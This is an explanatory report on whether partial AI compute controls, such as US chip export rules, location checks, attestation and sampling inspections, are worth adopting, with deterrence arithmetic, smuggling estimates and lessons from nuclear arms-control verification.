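# Partial enforcement of AI compute controls: whether imperfect measures are worth adopting while stronger ones are developed

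## What is a partial compute control?

A compute control is a rule or device that limits or monitors who uses artificial intelligence (AI) chips, where they use them, or what they use them for. "Compute" means computing power. A control is partial when some of its targets can evade it, or when it covers only some chips. Every compute control that governments operate today is partial in at least one of these ways, and most are partial in both. An interim measure is a partial control that a government adopts with the stated aim of replacing or strengthening it later.

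Most experience with partial compute controls so far comes from United States export controls. An export control is a law that bars a seller from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without permission, usually a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers these rules, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the restrictions several times since. Some chips still reach China through what officials call diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that this happens (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

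### AI chips and why they are easier to control than software

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind current AI. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. Developers use the chips to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers against huge amounts of data, and then to run it for users.

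Training a frontier AI model takes an enormous number of chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more and connecting more chips, because extra compute improved models fairly predictably. By early 2025, a frontier developer typically trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Running a popular model for all its users also takes thousands of chips, although a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen.

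The other ingredients of AI are data, algorithms and skilled people. Governments have a poor record of containing data and algorithms because anyone who has a file can easily copy it. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical goods, so two users can't use the same capacity at once, and whoever holds a chip can unplug it. Officials can also count chips and compare their published specifications. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need land, permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

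The supply of advanced AI chips also depends on very few firms. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government with influence over two or three of these companies has influence over nearly the whole supply.

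Compute is still difficult to control. An owner can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and an official who finds it cannot tell from the outside which models it runs.

### Limiting, verifying and enforcing

Compute controls do three jobs. Some limit access by restricting who can get chips. Others verify compliance by checking whether chips are where they should be and are being used as they should be. Others enforce the rules after a violation, when a government fines, prosecutes or cuts off the violator. Doing one of these jobs well doesn't guarantee that the others are done well.

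Nvidia and the US government both limited chip access for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, about a year apart. Neither step settled whether chips had been smuggled, which verification should have established. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were refused, but that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Commerce agents had investigated for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Commerce did not add the company to its Entity List, the official blacklist, until 23 November 2026.

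### The range of controls

The strength of a compute control depends mostly on how little it relies on the honesty of whoever holds the chip. The weakest control is licence paperwork, where an exporter names the buyer and the intended use, and officials decide from the documents. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that a smuggler can get around this by setting up a shell company for a few thousand dollars in hours or days, and that investigators can take years to expose it.

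Customer checks go further, because the seller must look into who owns and controls the buyer. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under a BIS rule of November 2026, exporters should also keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its own customers. These checks can still miss diversion that happens several sales later. Huang told the senators that it happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

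An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't verify that they stay there after the visit. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Remote location checks can run far more often than in-person visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already reports where chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

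With on-chip metering, a chip counts its operations and reports the total, so a regulator can compare the work its owner declares with the work it did. Location checks don't allow this comparison, since a chip in a permitted building may still be training a forbidden model.

The strongest control makes a chip run only with a valid licence. CNAS describes a design in which the chip uses up its licence as it computes, then slows down or switches off until it receives another. A smuggled chip would eventually slow down or switch off wherever it was, even if nobody had noticed it was missing. Metering and licence locks are both on-chip mechanisms, which are features built into or sealed to a chip that report on or restrict its use. Governments do not yet widely use either to control AI chips.

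### Attestation

A remote check is useless if the wrong machine can answer it. Attestation prevents this by requiring a chip to prove its identity and configuration in a message signed with a secret key built into the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that advanced AI chips already carry such keys.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Later, a verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip combines that number with a record of the low-level software it has loaded, signs the result with its secret key and sends it back. The verifier checks the signature with the public key. A recording of an old reply will fail because the number is new each time, and no other device can produce the signature because none has the secret key.

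A successful attestation shows that a particular chip has just replied with particular software on it, but not where the chip is, who is using it or why. Delay-based location verification limits where the chip can be by timing its signed reply to a question from a server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A dishonest holder can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer. Without the signature, a cheap computer left next to the server could answer in place of a chip that went abroad months ago.

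Metering also depends on attestation, because a usage report is of little use unless the regulator knows which chip sent it and that nobody has altered the counting software. A licence-locked chip uses the same cryptography with the roles reversed, so the authority signs the licence and the chip checks the signature.

All of it rests on the secret key staying secret and the chip staying intact. CNAS cautions that manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware on a bench. Even the strongest controls on the list would therefore be partial if companies built them with today's protections. (In debates over chip legislation "attestation" can also mean a company's written assurance about its chips. That is paperwork, with the weaknesses of paperwork.)

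### Three purposes

Governments may want a compute control to deny chips to a rival state, enforce rules on companies at home, or verify a treaty. How much evasion they can tolerate depends heavily on their goal.

Denial is largely a question of quantity. If a rival needs 100,000 chips in one place to train a frontier model, a control that lets a few thousand through may still hold it back. BIS built some of this tolerance into its November rule, which requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equal to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays. That is less than one per cent of the frontier cluster that O'Gara and colleagues describe. (The argument weakens with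 time. CNAS observes that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, so a leak that was harmless one year may matter a few years on.)

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A domestic regulator enforcing such a rule knows where the large data centres are and can back up its questions with courts and fines, so it mainly needs a trustworthy count of each company's computing. For this setting, where the companies cooperate, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests adapting counters that chips already contain. It reserves more elaborate designs, with a monitoring processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, for checks between countries.

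A treaty is the hardest case, because the party under inspection may be a government with its own laboratories, intelligence services and physical possession of the chips. Each side must check how the other uses its declared chips and whether it has hidden others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one way to cheat, in which a violator conducts forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then uses the results in a compute-intensive training run on its large, monitored clusters.

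The 2,400 chips from the Malaysian case are about 2 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster, and a policy of denial could still work despite losing that many if such cases were rare. Under a treaty, however, the same chips in an undeclared building could run dozens of copies of an advanced model or be used for the research the treaty forbids. The same location check can therefore be good enough to slow a rival's purchases but fail completely as a treaty check.

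### The dispute

American policy in December 2026 combines several partial controls. Eastland reports for Bloomberg that the most advanced chip the government allows China is Nvidia's H200, an older chip licensed case by case, and that Nvidia says it has stopped selling it there. The November rule, in force since the 19th, adds the limit on remote access and new licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congressional leaders have also agreed to put three more chip bills into the annual defence bill, but none is law yet. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a means of detecting diversion for exported chips.

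People who favour such measures accept that smugglers can beat them, but argue that they make smuggling more expensive and riskier. If paperwork is the only obstacle, evasion costs a few thousand dollars. Once inspectors start to visit, the smuggler also has to rent data-centre space, install the machines, take them out again and ship them, and each step involves more people who might talk. Regular location checks are harder still to evade, because the smuggler must keep up the deception for as long as the checks continue. Someone collecting a few hundred chips may accept these difficulties, but someone collecting 100,000 has to evade the controls many times. Supporters add that a working control can improve, since officials learn from the evasions they catch and manufacturers gain a reason to build better security. CNAS takes roughly this position. It urged policymakers to promote country-level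 location checks at once and to fund research into stronger mechanisms alongside. O'Gara and colleagues also see a benefit for honest buyers, because good evidence of where chips are could spare third countries from blanket restrictions.

Critics reply that a weak control can leave a government worse off than having none. The danger is false confidence, which means trusting a control more than its miss rate (the share of violations it fails to detect) justifies, and acting on that trust. The inspectors in Malaysia saw real chips in real racks, and anyone who relied on their visit had a less accurate belief than someone who had never asked. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, finds the same weakness in that bill. Its audits are "periodic" but need not be random or at short notice, so a data centre could move its contraband out before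 the auditors arrived.

Controls also push buyers away. CNAS, which supports location checks, warns that broad licence requirements on anything with American components give foreign firms a reason to design products without them. If enough firms did so, the United States would lose the leverage over the supply chain that makes controls possible. A weak measure may also be adopted instead of a better one. Rehman reads the Chip Security Act as letting the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, any one of which would be enough to comply. The department could then choose periodic audits instead of location checks, and Congress might consider the matter settled.

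In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association raised a more basic objection, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia has now announced its own location requirement for some customers, so the objection looks weak for basic tracking. It has more force against mechanisms that must withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat them.

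Supporters and critics can both be right about the same control. An inspection regime may double a smuggler's costs and still mislead the agency that runs it about how well it works. Which effect is larger depends on the miss rate, whether officials have a realistic estimate of it, and whether they later build a stronger control.

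## How can a control that can be evaded still be worth having?

A control can deter smuggling without catching most smugglers, because they weigh the possible gains against the possible losses. The figures in the calculations below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

### Making smuggling a bad bet

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $20 million (*v*) and can sell them in a forbidden country at a profit of $10 million (*g*). If officials catch the smuggler, they seize the chips and impose a $20 million penalty (*F*). With a chance *p* of capture, the smuggler makes (1 − *p*)*g* − *p*(*v* + *F*) on average, which falls to zero when *p* equals *g*/(*g* + *v* + *F*). Here that is 10/50, or 20 per cent. A smuggler who cares only about money should give up once the chance of capture passes that level, even though almost 80 per cent of shipments would still get through.

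The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. It rises to 33 per cent if either the government can't collect the penalty or the profit doubles to $20 million. The profit could easily double, because a control that makes chips scarce pushes up the price of smuggled ones. Detection also counts only when officials act on it. If they follow up half the cases they detect, they must detect 40 per cent of shipments to reach the original threshold of 20 per cent.

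A check can help even when a smuggler beats it, because beating it costs money. If staging a fake data centre for inspectors costs *c*, whether or not the trick works, the threshold becomes (*g* − *c*)/(*g* + *v* + *F*). If *c* is $4 million, the threshold drops from 20 to 12 per cent. If *c* is $10 million, the smuggler makes no profit even if never caught. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* bases its case for imperfect checks on this effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the same effect in nuclear treaties, where a country hiding banned missiles may have to build or alter facilities, and may then have less confidence in the missiles' military value.

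In practice, smugglers act on the risk they perceive, whereas the argument so far assumes they know the true odds of being caught and weigh them. A few well-publicised prosecutions may therefore deter more people than the true capture rate would, and a good check may have no deterrent effect if smugglers don't know about it.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors can detect diversion without checking every chip. If a data centre has diverted a share *d* of its chips and inspectors check *n* chosen at random from the full list, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Each check has a 1 − *d* chance of finding the chip in place, and inspectors miss the diversion only if they find all *n* chips in place.

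If 1 per cent of chips have been diverted, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, whether the stock is 100,000 chips or a million. One missing chip is enough to justify a full count. If only 0.1 per cent have been diverted, the chance that 300 checks find one falls to about 26 per cent, and inspectors would need roughly 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent.

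Suppose the check detects only half the diversions it encounters. This effectively halves *d*, and the chance of success falls from 95 to 78 per cent for the larger diversion and from 26 to 14 per cent for the smaller. If the check misses chips at random, doubling the number of checks makes up the loss. If the misses have a common cause, extra checks may achieve nothing. For example, an inspector who reads only the stickers will pass every replica that carries the right ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods* describes a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of staging non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped to China.

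### Sampling how chips have been used

The same mathematics can help inspectors find out what an owner has done with its chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to verify rules on large training runs by inspecting a small random sample of chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

In this scheme, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, pauses the work at random moments and copies the part of the model in memory to the owner's storage. It also records a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact data will produce. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the transcript behind each one. They then test whether the training described in the transcript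 would have produced the model fragment on the chip. If it would, they can see what the run was and whether it broke the rules. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that an owner couldn't leave some off the list inspectors choose from.

An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its firmware protections. Shavit therefore proposes that inspectors examine the chip itself, reasoning that most such attacks leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide.

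In Shavit's calculation, the share *d* from the sampling formula becomes the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip holds an incriminating fingerprint:

*d* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e<sup>−*fm*</sup>)

*H* is the number of operations in the run, *a* is the number of operations one chip performs in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days, and *C* is the number of chips the owner has. Each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, and rounds of inspection are *m* days apart.

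One of Shavit's cases is a run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, slightly above the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. Spread over a year, it needs about 4,030 H100s, which is 4 per cent of the stock of an owner with 100,000 chips. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average and are inspected every 30 days, a participating chip has a 95 per cent chance of holding a fresh fingerprint. Each chip picked at random therefore has a 3.8 per cent chance of exposing the run, and 60 picks a year give a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Spreading the run over a longer period barely helps the owner, because it uses fewer chips but exposes them to more rounds of inspection.

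A training run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would occupy ten H100s for a year. Inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 of the same 100,000 chips a year to catch it. For the whole world, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Catching that run would take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors each checking 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

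The arithmetic is encouraging, but the scheme was a design with open problems. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training an AI model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. The scheme also didn't cover hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Any training run small enough to fit on the exempt and untracked chips would escape detection, no matter how many of the other chips inspectors sampled.

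### Combining checks

If one check catches 50 per cent of violations and a second, independent check catches 40 per cent, together they miss 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. If the two fail for the same reasons, the second may catch only violations that the first also catches, and together they still miss 50 per cent. In the best case, they catch entirely different violations and miss only 10 per cent. A government therefore can't work out the pair's miss rate from the individual miss rates alone.

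The IAEA's inspections concentrated on the nuclear facilities that countries declared, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s they failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq. More visits to declared sites would still have left undeclared ones unchecked. The agency later began to draw on a broad range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

For chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests running remote location checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This should work better than two rounds of paperwork, since a forged invoice doesn't change the signal travel time that a location check measures, and an inspector can see that a server is missing even if someone has used a network trick to fool the location check. But both checks depend on an accurate list of chips, so they miss any chip that was never listed.

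### Large quantities and delay

Suppose a buyer wants 100,000 smuggled chips and moves them in 42 consignments of about 2,400, the size of the Malaysian case, each with a 10 per cent chance of capture. If the first capture exposes the whole network, on average about nine consignments get through first. They carry some 21,600 chips, enough for a substantial cluster but far short of the goal. If captures expose nothing beyond the consignments seized, the buyer loses about four consignments and still receives around 90,000 chips. The chance of detecting each consignment is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from what investigators do after a capture.

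Losing a few chips does limited harm because most of the concern about frontier AI is about models that need huge clusters. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute controls, partly to protect privacy, though they warn that some specialised models can be dangerous with little computing power. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents. It also cites a calculation that a developer could split a run of 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations into 58 pieces, each below a reporting threshold. Watching for big clusters would be much less useful if frontier developers could train this way, but it is still unclear whether they can.

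Even a buyer who eventually gets all the compute it wanted has lost time. If the compute used for notable models keeps doubling every six months, it quadruples in a year, so a cluster that arrives a year late is only a quarter as large relative to the frontier as it would have been on time. The delay also gives others an extra year to prepare defences against whatever the buyer intends to build, although the extra time is worth little if they don't use it.

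Arms-control negotiators have also valued delay. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles and allowed inspections for 13 years. Experts thought the missiles would be obsolescent by about the end of that period, so illegal production would matter less, according to an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016). Negotiators can't count on a similar date for AI. Today's chips will become obsolete, but better algorithms will let developers do more with them in the meantime.

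### How much verification is enough?

Nuclear negotiators also had to decide how many violations they could tolerate missing. During the arms-limitation talks of the 1970s, the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if American officials had high confidence that they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset any danger. The Reagan administration considered this standard too lax, because the Soviet Union could gain politically from violations that had no military effect. It wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect lesser violations that might need a political response. The Congressional Research Service finds that the two standards looked quite similar in practice, at least when officials were defending a treaty before the Senate.

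Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration, gave the best-known statement of the verification standard during the 1988 INF treaty hearings. He said the United States should detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). He told senators that the treaty offered "high confidence, not perfect confidence". In 1992 the secretary of state added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations. Detecting such patterns would matter for chips if a buyer collected thousands of them a few at a time.

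Under this standard a treaty can work well despite undetected violations. In early 1990 the United States learned of 72 undeclared Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe because East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, and inspectors verified the process. Hafemeister, who helped examine arms-control treaties on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judges that the six definite violations listed in the president's 1993 report had no military significance. They included two missiles left at a base and a ten-day refusal to let American equipment X-ray missiles leaving a factory.

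Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures by the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of treaty: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those banning nuclear tests. Weaker earlier systems missed major violations. IAEA inspections repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities, though each of the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. This is reasonable evidence that incomplete verification can be good enough, although nobody can count the violations that remain secret.

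Critics complained instead that governments don't respond to the violations they detect. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that since 1961 the United States had repeatedly detected Soviet violations and let the Soviet Union keep the gains. Critics and supporters also disagreed about which violations were significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed the SS-25 missile and missile-tracking radars among the most serious Soviet violations, while Hafemeister considers the radar at Krasnoyarsk a clear-cut violation with no military significance.

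The INF Treaty's later history gives the critics some support. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) recounts that on-site inspections ended in May 2001 and that the United States became aware of a Russian violation only after 2010. New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts* reports that the United States raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and published a finding in 2014. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

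### Does the standard work for AI?

To apply Nitze's test, officials must know which violations are significant. Arms controllers could count missiles and warheads, but a violation of compute limits can have a large effect even if it uses few operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than one per cent of the computing used to train it. A deeper difference, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while AI has no comparable method for detecting a potential harm before it happens. This is a strong objection to any treaty about what models can do, but a weaker one to limits on chip numbers, because inspectors can count chips.

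One way around the difficulty is to write the rule to fit the available checks. In an account published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank (NIPP, 2020), a former Senate intelligence staffer credits the INF Treaty and START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, with doing this. For AI, it would mean limiting very large clusters and training runs, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding, even if some smaller projects are also dangerous.

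Timing is the harder problem, because a training run lasts weeks or months and, as Shavit acknowledges, once it is over the owner can copy the model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. The other side can still demand to see a hidden missile destroyed when it is found late, but it may be impossible to eliminate every copy of a model.

Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days. Inspectors take a sample every 30 days, with a 50 per cent chance of finding the run each time, and officials then need 60 days to stop it. The inspectors have an 88 per cent chance of finding the run by the time it ends, but the chance of stopping it is only 50 per cent, because only a discovery in the first round leaves officials enough time to act. If officials needed 100 days, they would have no chance of stopping the run before it ended.

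Shavit's main estimates are for catching a run within 30 days of its end, which is soon enough to punish the owner but too late to prevent the model from being trained. To catch runs earlier, Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and continuing to sample. Catching a run at a quarter of its full size takes about four times as many checks, which seems practical for the largest runs. Earlier detection would not make officials act faster, though, and they blacklisted Megaspeed only about a year after the case reached the Justice Department.

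Nitze's standard therefore suits some compute controls better than others. A buyer accumulating chips over several years resembles a country building a missile force, and even late discovery can stop the next shipment. A single forbidden training run on chips already in place may achieve its purpose before anyone responds. Detecting such a run is useful mainly as a threat of later punishment, so the case for the control again depends on whether a potential violator, like the smuggler, thinks evasion is worth the risk.

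### Companies, criminal networks and states

That calculation gives very different results for different evaders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides them into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. The table applies the deterrence formula to an invented example of each.

| Evader | Gain if successful | Goods lost if caught | Penalty | Chance of capture needed to deter |
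|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $10m | $20m | $80m | 9% |
| Criminal network behind a shell company | $10m | $20m | none collected | 33% |
| State that badly wants the chips | $200m | $20m | none collected | 91% |

An established company has offices, executives and bank accounts within a court's reach, and it needs to keep buying chips, so even a modest chance of discovery may deter it. It will also tend to look for cheap ways around an on-chip mechanism, such as altering the firmware or disguising the work its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance* considers existing protections such as signed firmware adequate in principle against such methods.

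A criminal network has less to lose than a public company, since its members can abandon a shell company and start another. It may also be able to attack some chips physically, for example by disturbing a chip's voltage so that the chip accepts a false licence. Checks still raise the network's costs, and it loses money if authorities seize goods it has paid for. But fines that would deter a public company have little effect on people whom investigators can't identify.

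A state may accept the fine and the lost chips as a cost of a strategic programme. At the values in the table, it would still gain slightly if it were caught nine times out of ten. A state can also open chips in specialised laboratories and rewire their circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance* argues that even a state probably couldn't do this to thousands of chips one at a time. It treats a back door inserted during design or manufacture as a greater concern, because it would affect every chip in a production run. It recommends using the IAEA's approach against states, which is to make tampering leave evidence rather than try to make it impossible.

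Partial controls can make a state's AI programme slower and more expensive even if they deter nobody. If officials seize half of all chip shipments, the buyer pays, on average, for two shipments for each one that arrives. This attrition lasts only as long as officials keep making seizures. Evidence of tampering is useful only if exposure would harm the violator. Shavit's scheme assumes an owner who will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply, which fairly describes a country that has signed a treaty and wants the other members to stay in it. China never agreed to the American export controls, so it may lose chips and middlemen if it is caught, but it would not put a treaty at risk.

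## How much gets past existing chip controls, and what do they achieve?

Smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China since 2022, and Chinese companies have legally rented even more computing power in other countries. China still has far less AI computing power than the United States. The smuggling figures come from think tanks and research groups that extrapolate from a small number of known cases, so their ranges are very wide.

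### Estimates of smuggled chips

A year after the first restrictions, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or plausibly a few thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024. That figure is the median of a simulation, and CNAS warns against treating it as a count of confirmed cases. The true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

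The CNAS researchers modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order in bulk from server makers or chip companies, and divert part of what they buy. They chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts, and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

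In the CNAS model, smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. For inference (running finished models), the median was 6 per cent, with a range of 1 to 30 per cent.

Later estimates count H100-equivalents instead of chips. This unit measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to an H100's, so a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5. It leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules, counts as only 0.15, yet *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes it as arguably better than an H100 at running models. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS approach to 2025. Its median estimate for that year was 240,000 H100-equivalents until prosecutors announced the Super Micro case,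 which raised it to 312,000.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates in two ways how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with twelve publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to allow for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of grey-market dealers (probably 38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000. A weighted combination of the two estimates gives 660,000.

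| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 as its starting point and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers for that year from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the grey market, all three are wrong in the same direction.

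Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trading partners' records can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. If the whole gap is smuggling, and the chips cost as much as those in the Super Micro case, the gap amounts to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of Epoch AI's total.

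Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of the computing power physically inside China using Epoch AI's median estimate, and about a quarter using ChinaTalk's. Near the top of Epoch AI's range, they would make up more than half.

### Prosecutions, trade routes and Nvidia's denials

In 2025 Jensen Huang repeatedly denied that this trade existed, saying "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a Senate Banking Committee document. A CyberScoop opinion piece notes that in spring 2026 federal prosecutors charged six men in three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The Super Micro indictment accounted for $2.5 billion, most of the total. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes another case from the same month, in which three people allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million and falsely certified that the machines weren't going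 to China. In 2025 Singapore charged three men in a case involving $390 million of server sales.

Huang's concession to the Senate in December 2026 ended the argument over whether diversion happens, but its scale is still disputed. Culper Research, a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, alleges that China drove more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, partly through diversion and partly through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

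Two cases dominate the public evidence. Super Micro and Megaspeed together account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, while the smallest case involves a college student and six chips. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the number of chips the company imported and the number Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. Without Megaspeed, the list's total falls from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

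C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks, searched public records for smaller shipments. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly $270,000 each, which is little more than the price of one server in the $170 million case. In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS identified a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan.

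C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The buyers often placed the chips inside large multi-product orders, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's goods. One state-owned institute bought four A100s. Some of these chips may have entered China legally, since the A100 became restricted only in October 2022, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers had acquired almost 200,000 of them by then. But the records show that institutions with government and defence ties could still buy restricted chips through ordinary tenders.

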